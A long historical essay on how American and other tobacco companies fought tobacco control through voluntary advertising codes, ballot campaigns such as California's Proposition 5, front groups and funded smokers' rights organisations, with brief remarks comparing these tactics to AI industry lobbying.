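# Tobacco industry political tactics against tobacco control advocates, and their parallels in AI lobbying

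## What did tobacco companies want to stop, and how do we know their plans?

Tobacco control advocates are the health groups, researchers, officials and citizens who campaign for laws that reduce smoking. From the 1960s onward, American cigarette companies resisted them by disputing the science of smoking and disease, and by political tactics. These tactics included lobbying, election campaigns, voluntary codes of conduct, campaigns against under-age smoking, and many organisations that argued the companies' case under other names. Researchers know much about these tactics because lawsuits later forced the companies to publish their internal papers. The lobbying of other industries is now often compared to that of tobacco companies, most recently the lobbying of artificial intelligence (AI) developers.

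The main US manufacturers were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard, Brown & Williamson, American Tobacco and Liggett & Myers. They competed for smokers, but in politics they often worked together through the Tobacco Institute, their trade association and lobbying arm.

### The threats

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. It called for "appropriate remedial action" without specifying any, and attention turned to advertising and labels. The companies adopted a voluntary advertising code that year. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on every pack, and the same law barred the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, from taking new action on cigarette advertising for four years. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014)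 reports that observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange for the restriction on the commission.

Tobacco companies found television harder to manage. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to apply its Fairness Doctrine to cigarette commercials. The doctrine required broadcasters to air opposing views on controversial subjects. The three major networks ran 1,300 anti-smoking messages in 1968, which may have contributed to a fall in consumption from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on the air from 1971. Broadcasters no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again for a time.

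Limits on where people could smoke worried the companies more. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, Minnesota required separate smoking areas in 1975, and the city of Berkeley, California, followed in 1977. These early rules mostly separated smokers from non-smokers; smoke-free laws, which ban smoking in indoor workplaces or public places, came later. In 1978 the polling firm Roper told the Tobacco Institute that the industry could survive warnings and advertising limits, because they concerned only what the smoker did to himself. But nearly six in ten people now believed that smoking endangered non-smokers too, which Roper called "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far (quoted in *Tobacco War*, Glantz and Balbach's 2000 history of the California campaigns).

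Philip Morris estimated in a 1993 paper that smoking bans would cut consumption by three to five cigarettes a day per smoker and cost manufacturers over a billion dollars a year in profit. Hobart, Shopland and colleagues quote the estimate in *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control*, a review for the US National Cancer Institute. Local councils had already passed 397 smoking ordinances by the autumn of 1989. Councils were hard for a national lobby to influence because the people asking for the law were often the councillors' own neighbours.

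Taxes also threatened sales by raising the price of cigarettes. In 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the price of a pack and gave a fifth of the proceeds to tobacco control. The state's spending on tobacco control rose from almost nothing to over $100 million a year, so the tax funded the companies' opponents. In 1993 President Clinton proposed an additional federal tax of 75 cents a pack to help finance his health care reform.

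Federal agencies added to the pressure in the same decade. The Environmental Protection Agency classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in December 1992, and the federal workplace safety agency proposed to regulate smoking at work in 1994. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine and issued a rule in 1996. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2000. By then, the Justice Department had filed the lawsuit that ended in a racketeering judgment against the companies in 2006.

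### From health to freedom

The companies knew they lacked credibility when they defended themselves. A 1982 study for the Tobacco Institute found that open industry opposition to a proposed non-smokers' rights law raised support for it. Hobart and colleagues quote one of the Institute's lobbyists as saying "I lose all credibility" once people identified him as its representative, so he worked behind the scenes whenever he could.

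The industry also wanted to keep the debate away from health. In 1978 California voted on Proposition 5, a citizens' initiative to ban smoking in public places, with some exemptions, and to put partitions between smokers and non-smokers in offices and restaurants. Early polls, including the industry's own, showed three-to-one support. SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*, a page on a watchdog group's wiki, excerpts a presentation from that year in which the Tobacco Institute said research had confirmed that the industry could not win a fight over health. The Institute concluded that the industry had to move the argument to ground that was "more distant and less volatile", and that the most promising choice was "government intrusion into our lives". Ed Grefe, the Philip Morris vice president who helped run the campaign, recalled that his biggest internal argument was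 over stopping the other companies from putting out a brochure on health. A colleague, Jim Stockdale, wanted to ask voters to reject "further governmental encroachment on individual rights".

Voters heard arguments about cost as well as freedom, and the cost argument may have been more effective. In December 1977 the industry's pollster, Lance Tarrance, had tested several arguments against the measure, and Glantz and Balbach report that only the cost to taxpayers changed opinion. At a cost of $0.5 million, 71.2 percent of respondents would vote yes. That fell to 53.6 percent at $5 million and 41.4 percent at $20 million. The industry then hired a consulting firm, Economic Research Associates, which estimated the cost at about $43 million. Almost half of that was for No Smoking signs in state buildings, and that part was based on an arithmetic error. To estimate the length of wall that would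 need signs, the consultants took the square root of 207.2 million square feet of office space and got 14.4 million feet instead of 14.4 thousand. With the error corrected, the signs would cost $19,700 instead of $19.7 million.

The measure's supporters had both the poll and the report, and suspected that the consultants had produced the number the campaign needed. The sequence of events supports that suspicion but does not prove that anyone made the error on purpose. Exposing the error did little good. Few reporters followed the mathematics, and Grefe considered the mistake irrelevant because he thought an opponent who had to argue about the size of a cost had already lost. The companies spent $6.4 million, the supporters spent $633,465, and 54 percent of voters rejected the measure.

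Yet surveys after the election found that 71 percent still favoured "some regulation" of smoking in public. The companies had defeated one law without changing public opinion much, so they had to use the same tactic again when a second initiative came up in 1980. SourceWatch's *How many times do we have to say "No?"* describes the plan for that campaign, which was to convert a 72 percent "pro-restriction attitude" into "anti-government regulation sentiment".

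### Front groups, allies and astroturfing

Arguments about liberty and taxes sound more convincing from a citizen than from a cigarette maker. The companies used several methods to find citizens to make these arguments, and the terms for these methods overlap.

A front group appears independent, but an outside interest created it, or largely funds or directs it, without prominently disclosing this. Californians for Common Sense, the committee that campaigned against Proposition 5, is a clear example. It presented itself as a group of concerned local citizens, but the tobacco companies supplied more than 99 percent of its money. Five company representatives visited its offices at least once a month, and in the final weeks they held telephone conferences on the campaign almost daily.

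A third-party ally is an existing organisation that argues a company's case, with or without payment, and may have its own reasons to do so. Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market think tank co-founded in 1984 by the industrialist David Koch, took at least $5.3 million from tobacco companies between 1991 and 2002 (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2014, *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'*). It also took money from oil, chemical and drug companies. It opposed taxes in general, so it would very likely have opposed cigarette taxes without any tobacco money, though perhaps it would have made fewer telephone calls to Congress.

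Astroturfing means making a campaign that an interest organises and pays for look like a spontaneous citizens' movement. In June 1988 a speaker told the Tobacco Institute's executive committee about "Commuters for Fair Treatment", a front group the industry had set up behind the scenes to protest against a smoking ban on public transport in Massachusetts. SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Public Smoking Program State Activities Division* summarises the speech. The group was also an example of astroturfing because it suggested that passengers had organised the protest themselves. Other front groups did not present themselves as citizens' movements. The name Restaurants for a Sound Voluntary Policy, for instance, suggested an ordinary business association.

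Writers on tobacco do not always distinguish front groups from allies that took company money. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) counts as a front group any organisation that tobacco companies created "and/or funded", which would put Citizens for a Sound Economy in the same class as a committee invented for one election. The distinction matters because revealing who runs a front group destroys its claim to speak for local citizens, whereas an ally that took a donation may still believe its argument, which therefore needs an answer. Some bodies, such as the National Smokers Alliance of the 1990s, had real members as well as company money and are harder to classify.

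### Where the documents came from

In May 1994 an anonymous source, "Mr. Butts", sent about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and co-author of *Tobacco War*. He gave them to the university library, and the company sued to have them removed but lost. Also in 1994, four states sued the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. When Minnesota settled in 1998, its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, insisted that the companies make public the millions of pages he had obtained for the case. They had to maintain public depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. Later in 1998 the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states required the US companies to post their documents online, and in 2002 the UCSF Library began gathering the documents into one searchable archive.

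Court-ordered disclosure by Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds ended in September 2021. *Tobacco documents* (Glantz, 2021) reports that the archive then held 15,022,232 documents, or about 92.5 million pages, and that 1,033 papers, books, news stories and government reports had used it.

Nobody can read that much, so researchers use a snowball search. They start with a few terms, read what comes up, and search again for the people, firms and project names they find there. *Hiding in the Shadows*, a study of how Philip Morris fought rules on disclosing cigarette ingredients, is a typical example. One opening search returned 11,963 documents, and in the results the researchers found a communications firm called Chayet. They searched for the firm and then for its employees by name, which led them to further organisations that had opposed the rules. They also looked at papers with neighbouring Bates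 numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers stamp on documents in litigation. When a search returns too many hits, researchers commonly read only the first 50 to 350, as *Use of a Critical Constructivist, Community-Engaged Approach to Understand Commercial Determinants* explains, so they can easily miss a relevant paper.

Readers can follow such a trail themselves. Pepples's *Campaign Report-Proposition 5* (1978) is a confidential account by Brown & Williamson's vice president for law. Its Tufts University catalogue entry lists the people and organisations it names, including unions, chambers of commerce and restaurant associations. Searching for one of them, Woodward & McDowell, which managed the campaign, turns up the firm's own report, which discusses the problem of opponents attacking the campaign for its tobacco funding. AI has made this kind of work faster. *INDRA (2026)* describes a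 tool, built on Anthropic's Claude model, that answers questions about UCSF's collections and other industry archives, with safeguards to ensure that its quotations are verbatim. The tool also reports when the documents a user has selected do not contain an answer, although other documents in the archive might.

### What company papers can and cannot show

Internal documents are most useful for showing motive, money and planning. After the vote on Proposition 5, Pepples calculated that if the law had led each California smoker to smoke one fewer cigarette a day, the industry would have lost $5.9 million after tax in the first year. At that rate, the $6.4 million campaign would pay for itself in about a year. No outsider could have established so exactly why the companies thought the money was well spent.

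They are much less use for judging whether a tactic worked. Writing to a newspaper on behalf of the Liggett Group, Seidensticker (1979) argued in *Role of Tobacco Companies Distorted* that Californians had rejected Proposition 5 because they preferred individual choice to regulation, not because of the industry's money. We cannot refute him from Pepples's accounts. The initiative had its own weak points, including an exemption for rock concerts that the industry mocked in its radio advertisements, and separating their effect from that of the spending would take surveys of voters or comparisons with other elections.

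The archive also contains plans that were never carried out. For the Proposition 5 campaign, the industry prepared advertisements about "other people's smoke" and tested them in Madison, Wisconsin. It held them ready in case health came to dominate the last days of the campaign, but never ran them. Woodward & McDowell also pressed for advertisements ridiculing the state legislature, but the companies refused because they would have to deal with the legislature for years. A researcher who found only the scripts or the proposal could easily conclude that the advertisements had run. Papers from public relations firms need particular care because many are pitches for business.

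Other company documents are missing altogether. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* notes that tobacco companies have a history of destroying documents, so it treats its findings as conservative. The availability of documents also depends on which companies were defendants. British American Tobacco's Chinese subsidiary was not one, so *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* had limited access to the subsidiary's documents and also drew on newspapers and policy documents.

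Much of the research comes from a small group that supports tobacco control. Glantz was the technical expert of the campaign for Proposition 5, received the leaked papers in 1994, and is an author of two of the main studies used above. *Tobacco War* discloses his part in the events. The foundation that helped establish the UCSF archive also funded SourceWatch's tobacco pages from 2006 to 2009. Fallin and colleagues end their abstract by advising advocates on how to counter the opposition. Sources that agree may not be independent of each other. For example, the National Cancer Institute review takes its account of the 1982 study from a 1991 article that Glantz co-wrote.

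The quotations are easy to check, because most studies give a Bates number and the archive is free. A reader can look up the whole document and see who wrote it, for whom, and whether it was a draft. Evidence from outside the companies also helps, and sometimes changes the account. Glantz and Balbach write that campaign spokesmen denied the industry's financial role in Proposition 5 until disclosure filings proved it. But Hollis (1978), in *The No and Yes Picture on Antismoking Initiative*, reported on 2 October, five weeks before the vote, that tobacco companies were funding the "no" side. Attentive voters could therefore have known who was paying, but not that five company men were supervising the citizens' committee.

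## Did the industry's own advertising codes restrain advertising?

In 1964, American cigarette companies adopted a voluntary advertising code, which they wrote themselves and no law enforced. The code changed details of their advertisements, such as the age of the models and the wording about filters. It had little effect on their general appeal and did not limit their number.

The companies had already made two concessions over young people. In June 1963 the major manufacturers stopped advertising in college newspapers, where they had accounted for nearly 40 percent of all advertising. In July the Tobacco Institute advised its members to use only adult models. By August a new campaign promoted Lucky Strike as a cigarette that "separates the men from the boys", and rival manufacturers complained that one company's conduct was hurting them all. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966), a master's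 thesis, describes the episode using the trade press, the advertisements and Pontius's experience in advertising.

### A code to head off a rule

The Surgeon General's committee released its report on 11 January 1964, and about a week later the Federal Trade Commission proposed a three-part rule. Every pack and advertisement would carry a strong health warning. Advertisers would need proof to imply that smoking was healthy or that one brand was less hazardous than another. Claims about filters would have to use a standard measurement approved by the Commission.

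The companies objected most to warnings in advertisements. Bowman Gray, the chairman of R.J. Reynolds, said warnings "would subvert the purpose of advertising". At the Commission's hearings in March, industry spokesmen argued that "regulation of this sort is the job of Congress", where the industry had many supporters. The Tobacco Institute's lawyers told the Commission that the companies had been working on an advertising code for some time.

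Competitors who agree on how to advertise may break antitrust law, so the companies consulted the Justice Department before announcing their code. TIME reported in May 1964 that they had won immunity, while Pontius found that the department gave no immediate answer. Nine manufacturers announced the code around the start of May, less than four months after the Surgeon General's report. TIME called it "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the Commission's controls.

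Some people in the business did not expect the code to affect them much. The advertising manager of U.S. Tobacco predicted no change, and an executive at one of American Tobacco's agencies said his firm had already been following its provisions for eight months.

### The terms and the administrator

Under the code, companies could not advertise in programmes or publications "directed primarily to persons under twenty-one years of age", in school and college media, or in comics. Models had to be at least 25 and look at least that old. Advertisements could not show athletes as smokers, show people smoking during or just after activity that took unusual stamina, or represent smoking as "essential to social prominence, distinction, success, or sexual attraction".

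The code allowed some health claims, although press summaries tended to treat it as a ban on them. A company could make a health claim if the code's administrator found it significant and scientifically supported, if the advertisement carried a disclaimer he approved, or if he judged the claim immaterial.

Enforcement depended entirely on the administrator, whom the companies had picked, because the code denied everyone else the right to sue under it. He was not allowed to have a financial interest in tobacco, and on paper he was powerful. He had to approve advertisements before they ran, and his decision was final. He could publicize violations and charge a company up to $100,000 for each one in "liquidated damages", a sum that the parties to a contract agree on in advance.

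The companies picked Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, who at first seemed strict. He met the Commission and the Surgeon General before he met the companies, and he considered limiting advertisements to a picture of the pack. He told the companies that he would judge the total impression an advertisement made and would not approve one that linked a brand to romance or business success. By December 1964 he was reviewing 30 or 40 items a day and said he had required changes in most of the advertisements he saw. He was much less strict about where advertisements appeared. He let the manufacturers decide whether a television programme appealed to people under 21, and did not check the audiences himself.

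### One commercial, before and after

The code took effect on 1 January 1965. Pontius compared advertisements from the months before with later ones, and his best example is a television commercial for Camel.

In the 1964 version, men in a weather plane fly through a hurricane, reach clear sky and light their cigarettes. The announcer tells the viewer that he is flying "smack into angry black clouds" and can relax once he is through, because it is "Camel Time". The version Meyner approved used identical pictures, but the announcer described an ordinary working day for men whose office was "six miles up" and added that there was "nothing to it when you do it every day". Agency staff estimated that re-recording the voice cost about $400.

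The relevant clause covers distinction and success. Read literally, it might not have prohibited even the first version, because the men get through the storm before they smoke and nobody suggests that the cigarette was essential to their success. But both versions should have failed Meyner's test of the total impression, because a viewer still saw brave, capable men rewarding themselves with a Camel. The companies could use the word "essential" to defend almost any glamorous scene. Meyner seems to have edited the script but approved the images, despite what he had told the companies.

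Other brands made similar changes. Newport's jingle changed from "smokes fresher" to "tastes fresher". Parliament's "recessed filter" became "the filter that's in -- recessed in", which Pontius thought might even strengthen the suggestion of health, since "in" was slang for fashionable.

The code had some effect. Testimonials from sports heroes ended, models looked older, and Philip Morris had to rename its Multifilter brand because Meyner did not allow descriptive words for filters. But the code did not limit how much a company could advertise. Philip Morris announced its heaviest network television schedule ever for 1965, the code's first year.

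### What Congress gave and took away

The Commission went ahead with its rule despite the code. In June 1964 its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, surprised a House committee by announcing that the rule was final and would require warnings on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. The Commission postponed the rule after the committee's chairman, Oren Harris, asked it to wait until Congress could legislate.

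The labelling law of July 1965 required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous To Your Health" from January 1966. For four years, it barred the Commission and other federal agencies from requiring warnings in advertisements. It also kept the states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. The House had wanted the bar on the Commission to be permanent. Gray had asked for much the same arrangement, with a factual statement on packs and none in advertisements.

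Pontius believed that the code "obviously" helped the industry win this. Tobacco's supporters in the Senate argued that the companies deserved a chance to show what the code could do, and the president of the broadcasters' association warned that compulsory warnings in advertisements could damage self-regulation. But the companies had other help. They brought so many sympathetic doctors to the hearings that, according to the journal *Science*, legislators believed there was "no more evidence against tobacco than there is against tomato soup". Advertisers invoked the First Amendment, and members from tobacco states were influential in both houses.

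The code's results are also hard to credit, because the code had been in force for only about three months when the hearings opened. Dixon wrote to the Senate that spring that it had "produced no material improvements in cigarette advertising". Most likely, the code gave legislators a respectable reason for a compromise that many of them already wanted.

When the limit on the Commission was about to expire in 1969, members of Congress from tobacco states introduced bills to make it permanent. That year the Federal Communications Commission threatened to ban cigarette commercials from the air. TIME's *Tobacco* (1969) reported that Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, had offered on behalf of all nine manufacturers to stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970. This concession went far beyond anything in the code, and the companies made it only when an agency with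 power over broadcasters was ready to act.

### What became of the enforcement

Lorillard was the first company to leave the code, after fifteen months. In March 1966 the Commission reversed an earlier policy and began to encourage advertisers to state their cigarettes' tar and nicotine yields. Meyner refused to follow the new policy. Lorillard resigned that month, and the trade press soon reported that it was preparing to advertise its figures. The $100,000 charge applied only to companies subject to the code, so it could not stop a company from leaving.

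Richards, Tye and Fischer (1996), in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, compared cigarette advertising over the 32 years after the code's adoption with the code's main provisions. They concluded that companies had regularly violated both the letter and the spirit of the code. They also found that the industry had "quietly dismantled" the administrative and enforcement provisions soon after adopting them, and that a revised code in 1990 omitted them. Throughout that time, the companies kept citing the code to governments as evidence that they promoted tobacco responsibly.

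It is unclear whether Meyner ever collected any damages. If he did not, that would not by itself prove he was lenient. He saw advertisements in advance and could demand changes, so a company would normally have had to defy or bypass him to violate the code. After the review system ended, nobody was in a position to find violations.

A historical review of this kind can show that violations recurred, but not how many advertisements would have run without a code. Some of the later advertising is nonetheless hard to reconcile with the original promises. The 1964 text required drawn smokers to look at least 25 "in dress and otherwise", a rule that is difficult to apply to a cartoon animal such as Joe Camel. In a 1996 press release, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, described R.J. Reynolds's latest Camel campaign, in which Joe Camel gambled in Las Vegas and attended a laser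 show. Smokers could collect "Camel cash" to buy watches and CD players.

### The case for self-regulation, and a different complaint

Meyner said it was better for the industry to regulate itself, and there was a practical case for that. In the 1940s the Commission pursued misleading health claims one company at a time, and while it investigated one, the others invented new claims. An administrator who sees every advertisement before it runs, and answers in a week or two, can in principle do better than a regulator who has to go to court afterwards. The weakness was that the companies had designed the arrangement and could abandon it.

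Calfee (1985), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, made a different criticism in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, arguing that the codes and the Commission's own rules had suppressed useful competition. Cigarette makers as a group gain if nobody mentions disease, but a single company can gain by reminding smokers of their fears and suggesting that its own brand is less dangerous. It wins customers from its rivals, while the whole industry shares the loss from people who stop smoking. Small companies have the most to gain from this, so an agreement to keep quiet tends to break down unless the government supports it.

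Calfee thought the history supported this. In the early 1950s companies competed by making alarming health claims, and sales fell sharply. The Commission then issued guidelines that ended nearly all such claims. Between 1957 and 1960 it tolerated advertising of tar and nicotine figures, and sales-weighted average yields fell by more than a third. In 1960 it arranged an industry-wide agreement to stop advertising the figures, and the decline in yields slowed.

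The 1964 code fits his argument well. In December 1964, American Tobacco removed the tar and nicotine figures from its Carlton packs, saying it was complying with Meyner. Its new advertisements instead called Carlton "light" and "mild", which still implied that the cigarette was safer. After the Commission changed its policy in 1966, American put the figures back.

So the code was most restrictive about information that could have turned smokers against the industry as a whole. The figures may not have protected smokers, because people who switch to low-tar cigarettes often inhale more deeply or smoke more cigarettes, so machine measurements exaggerate the benefit. Researchers established this after Calfee wrote, but his account of the companies' incentives does not depend on the health benefit. It explains why cigarette makers might sincerely want a code that binds their rivals.

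### Agreements in Britain and elsewhere

British governments negotiated with the companies for decades. From 1971 the two sides made a series of voluntary agreements on pack warnings and advertising, and they added one on sports sponsorship in 1977. *Bringing you the best*, a history of the cigarette maker John Player & Sons and its sponsorship of cricket, quotes market research from 1956 for its parent company, Imperial Tobacco. The researchers were already advising the company to recruit smokers between about 15 and 23, and to calm fears about health by showing sportsmen who smoked. Sponsoring cricket associated a cigarette maker's name with healthy young men without a conventional advertisement.

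Researchers documented that British children were still widely exposed to tobacco marketing after an agreement that was supposed to restrict it. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites this as evidence that companies circumvented the agreements. Exposure alone does not prove a breach, because a weak agreement may permit a lot of marketing that children see, but a weak agreement would serve the companies' purpose about as well as a breached one.

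The same article describes a 1989 strategic planning document prepared for a major tobacco company based in Britain. According to the article, the document shows that companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective, and promoted them to prevent effective legislation and to improve their credibility with governments and access to ministers. If an outside adviser wrote the document, it is better evidence of the advice the company received than of what its directors believed.

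Documents from the Middle East support the same conclusion more explicitly. In 1995 Charles Hay, of the industry body META in Dubai, wrote to members about devising a voluntary code. The code was to set out "all marketing freedoms not already proscribed" and serve as "a demonstration of responsibility with Government". *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes his letter and a later plan for dealing with a proposed advertising ban. The planners would prepare a list of reasonable concessions and offer the health ministry a youth programme, hoping to settle the matter "for many years to come".

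With help from British American Tobacco, Rothmans and R.J. Reynolds, the Tobacco Institute of India promoted its own code before the health ministry introduced a bill in December 1994. India's advertising standards body proposed a stricter code, which the institute rejected, partly because it banned celebrity testimonials (*Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*). R.J. Reynolds had agreed to a ban on such testimonials in the United States thirty years earlier. The difference was probably due to what each government was threatening to do.

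Tobacco companies in Malaysia later managed to soften even a law. In 2004 the government banned packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes, which are cheap enough for children to buy. The *SEATCA Tobacco Industry Interference Index* reports that a cabinet directive then deferred the ban until May 2010 to help the industry. Guidance under the global tobacco treaty now advises governments not to accept voluntary codes in place of law, but a law also has no effect while ministers defer it.

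### What makes a code bind

Codes in other industries help show which features matter, and the same features are worth looking for in AI companies' safety promises.

A code's terms have to be clear enough for an outsider to recognise a breach. The tobacco code's phrase "directed primarily" to people under 21 left room for advertising on any programme that adults also watched. American alcohol companies instead promise not to advertise where under-age people make up more than 28.4 percent of the audience. Yet *Harmful Marketing* (2025) reports that companies often disregard these codes, because no independent body monitors or enforces them.

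The terms also have to restrict something that matters. When West German cigarette makers proposed limits on advertising to the young in 1965 and 1966, the Federal Cartel Office objected that the companies did not plan to cut their total spending. Officials reasoned that if the agreement would not reduce the industry's profits, it would not reduce smoking, and so could not count as a health measure (*Inhaling Democracy*). That seems too strict as a general rule, since a company could lose young smokers and make up the profit elsewhere, but whether a code would reduce profits is a good first question to ask about it.

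Outside monitoring can find advertisements that companies understate or leave out of their own reports. In Australia, the food company Simplot reported that advertisements for its fish fingers had accidentally run during children's programmes on some occasions. Researchers who obtained the broadcasting data counted 139 showings, according to *Compliance with children's television food advertising regulations in Australia*. They also found advertisements during children's viewing hours for products made by Ferrero, Coca-Cola and Kraft, which had reported none.

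Who judges complaints also matters. Canada has two codes for promoting medicines, one run by the drug companies' own association and one by a separate board on which industry has substantial input. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* covers ten years of complaints under both. The association received six complaints and upheld none. The board received 41 complaints, containing 114 allegations, and upheld 71 percent of the allegations. The contrast is only suggestive, because six is a small number and the two sets of complaints may have differed in merit. Competitors made 40 of the 47 complaints, which supports Calfee's view that companies care about codes mainly as a way to restrain each other.

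Penalties have little effect if the companies can dissolve the office that imposes them, or if a member can resign, as Lorillard did. In 1972 the six largest American cigarette makers agreed to put health warnings in their printed advertisements under a consent order with the Federal Trade Commission. A consent order is a settlement that the government can enforce in court, and no company could resign from it.

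## Were the smokers' rights groups real movements?

An advertising code might impress Congress or a federal agency, but it didn't help tobacco companies when residents asked their town for a smoking ordinance. The companies needed local residents on their side, so from the mid-1980s they tried to organise smokers. Smokers' rights groups oppose smoking restrictions in the name of smokers. Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the industry, reports that tobacco companies have created or planned such groups in at least 26 countries since 1979. Many of the American groups had real members with real grievances, but the companies usually chose the causes and paid the organisers, and many members did very little.

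### R.J. Reynolds organises its customers

In 1986 R.J. Reynolds started its Partisan Project. In a letter that November, the company complained that a lack of public opposition to smoking rules had "created the perception that smokers don't care about their rights". The project was meant to correct this "misconception". R.J. Reynolds had a database of millions of smokers. According to SourceWatch's *Partisan Project*, the company contacted those who agreed with it on at least one of its main issues and gave them arguments, media training and opportunities to protest. A 1987 plan, described in SourceWatch's *Building a Public Constituency*, set the goal of creating "the largest, most vocal constituency of individuals in America", with groups in all 50 states.

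It may not have been a misconception. SourceWatch reports that the speaker who told the Tobacco Institute's executive committee about Commuters for Fair Treatment in June 1988 also admitted that smokers had so far been "less than willing to stand up for themselves".

R.J. Reynolds relied on field coordinators to change that. They recruited members and held meetings, and Fallin and colleagues found that they also supplied agendas, petitions, letters to editors and elected officials, and a script for telephoning officials. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen* describes how a local group began with a presentation that never mentioned health or the rights of non-smokers. At the end, the audience signed up for the next monthly meeting. R.J. Reynolds then gave the new group a toll-free hotline and a newsletter with alerts about local smoking issues. The Tobacco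 Institute provided a kit with draft letters and preprinted postcards to officials, so members didn't have to write their own.

The groups still needed volunteers to do work such as posting letters, and some struggled to find them. SourceWatch's *Smokers Rights Groups* quotes at length from a weekly report that a coordinator in the south-western states sent the company in November 1990. One local leader was frustrated because "all they want to do is gripe but do nothing about it". Another had resigned as president because, she said, her members only wanted to sit around and get drunk. The coordinator could find only five people around Flagstaff, Arizona, who might help. Another group had 20 people at every monthly meeting, but none of them wanted to do anything. A "Smokers Rights Ball" had raised $100.

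The report also describes some successes. Two groups had persuaded local hospitals, one of them a veterans' hospital, to reopen smoking rooms on the ground floor, and were asking for rooms on every floor. Patients who smoked would have wanted those rooms even without R.J. Reynolds, so this is good evidence that some groups served their members as well as the company. The complaints in the report are even more believable, because a coordinator had every reason to tell his employer that things were going well.

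R.J. Reynolds later moved the work to outside firms. Two of its former coordinators, James Ellis and Doug Goodyear, set up Ramhurst in 1993 with R.J. Reynolds's support, and by 1994 Ramhurst was coordinating the groups. Walt Klein & Associates, where Goodyear had been a vice president, provided supporting services. R.J. Reynolds paid Ramhurst $2.6 million in 1994, according to internal documents cited in SourceWatch's *Ramhurst*. Part of Ramhurst's job was to develop groups that would "speak out on issues important to the Company".

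Taxes were one of those issues. In 1993 smokers' rights groups in Massachusetts mailed New Englanders a reminder of the Boston Tea Party and a warning that the federal cigarette tax could rise from 24 cents a pack to $1.24 "or maybe even $2.24". The increase President Clinton proposed that year would have brought it to 99 cents.

### The National Smokers Alliance

Philip Morris built a single national organisation instead. In a draft plan of July 1993, the company complained that lobbying was getting harder and that even members of Congress from tobacco states were "losing heart for defending smokers' rights". It worked with Burson-Marsteller, a large public relations firm that had set up a unit for grassroots lobbying the year before. That unit created the National Smokers Alliance in 1993, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Astroturfing*.

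The Alliance's president, Thomas Humber, had directed government affairs at Brown & Williamson and then handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller. Its vice president, Gary Auxier, had worked on the same account. Stauber's *National Smokers Alliance*, an expanded version of a 1994 article, lists directors and advisers from both parties, including a former co-chairman of the Republican National Committee, two Connecticut Democrats and Pierre Salinger, a Burson-Marsteller executive and former White House press secretary. Philip Morris provided almost all of the Alliance's money but presented the group as independent of the industry.

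Many smokers first heard of the Alliance through full-page newspaper advertisements with a toll-free number. Callers received three free months of its newsletter, ten membership cards for recruiting others, and a supply of stickers. Smokers could write on the stickers how much they had spent in a shop or restaurant and leave them there. A member who signed up ten people at $10 each could win a T-shirt. The Alliance also paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to recruit members in bars and bowling alleys in at least eight cities. Stauber (1994), in *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance*, took these details from the group's newsletter.

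*Consent and counter-mobilization* (Givel, 2007) connects these methods to the "consent engineering" of Edward Bernays and Harold Lasswell, two early theorists of propaganda. In this theory, a public relations specialist starts with the policy a client wants and then shapes public opinion to support it. An ordinary pressure group starts with what its members want and then looks for a way to get it. The health groups also lobbied and tried to change minds, but Givel found that they did so without a national front group created by a public relations firm.

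### What the membership figures measure

Eric Schippers, who ran the membership drive, said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 members in the first two months. That is about 222 sign-ups per recruiter, or roughly five per working day. The figure is plausible, because a student who spends an evening in a bar full of smokers can probably get five of them to sign a card.

But a signature collected like that does not show that the signer would pay dues, write a letter or vote for a candidate because of smoking. Some signers may not even have agreed with the Alliance, since half of smokers favoured stricter government regulation of tobacco, according to Stauber. The number of recruits also depends heavily on how many recruiters a sponsor hires, so Philip Morris could have made the membership grow faster by paying more students, without any change in what smokers thought.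 The same caution applies to an AI campaign that pays for sign-ups.

Money is a better measure of commitment. By mid-1994 the Alliance claimed more than 300,000 members. If each had paid $10, they would have raised over $3 million, more than R.J. Reynolds paid Ramhurst for a year's work. Since Philip Morris was supplying almost all the Alliance's funds, most members cannot have paid close to $10.

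The last figure is the least convincing. When the National Smokers Alliance (2001) announced its dissolution in January 2001, it said that it "was comprised of over 3 million members", or about one in seventeen of the 50 million smokers it aimed to represent. Philip Morris had withdrawn its support by July 1999, when Humber asked Lorillard for money in a letter described in SourceWatch's *W Thomas Humber*. One dollar a year from each member would have funded a substantial organisation, yet Humber said that carrying on would require "a massive diversion of energy and resources to fundraising". The three million may have included everyone who had ever signed a card or called the phone number.

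The list was still useful to Philip Morris. The Alliance used it to send a first-class mailing to hundreds of thousands of smokers, asking them to write to the federal workplace safety agency to oppose its proposed rules on smoking at work. Even if only one in a hundred had written, the agency would have received thousands of letters. The number who wrote would be much better evidence than the membership figure of whether the Alliance was a movement.

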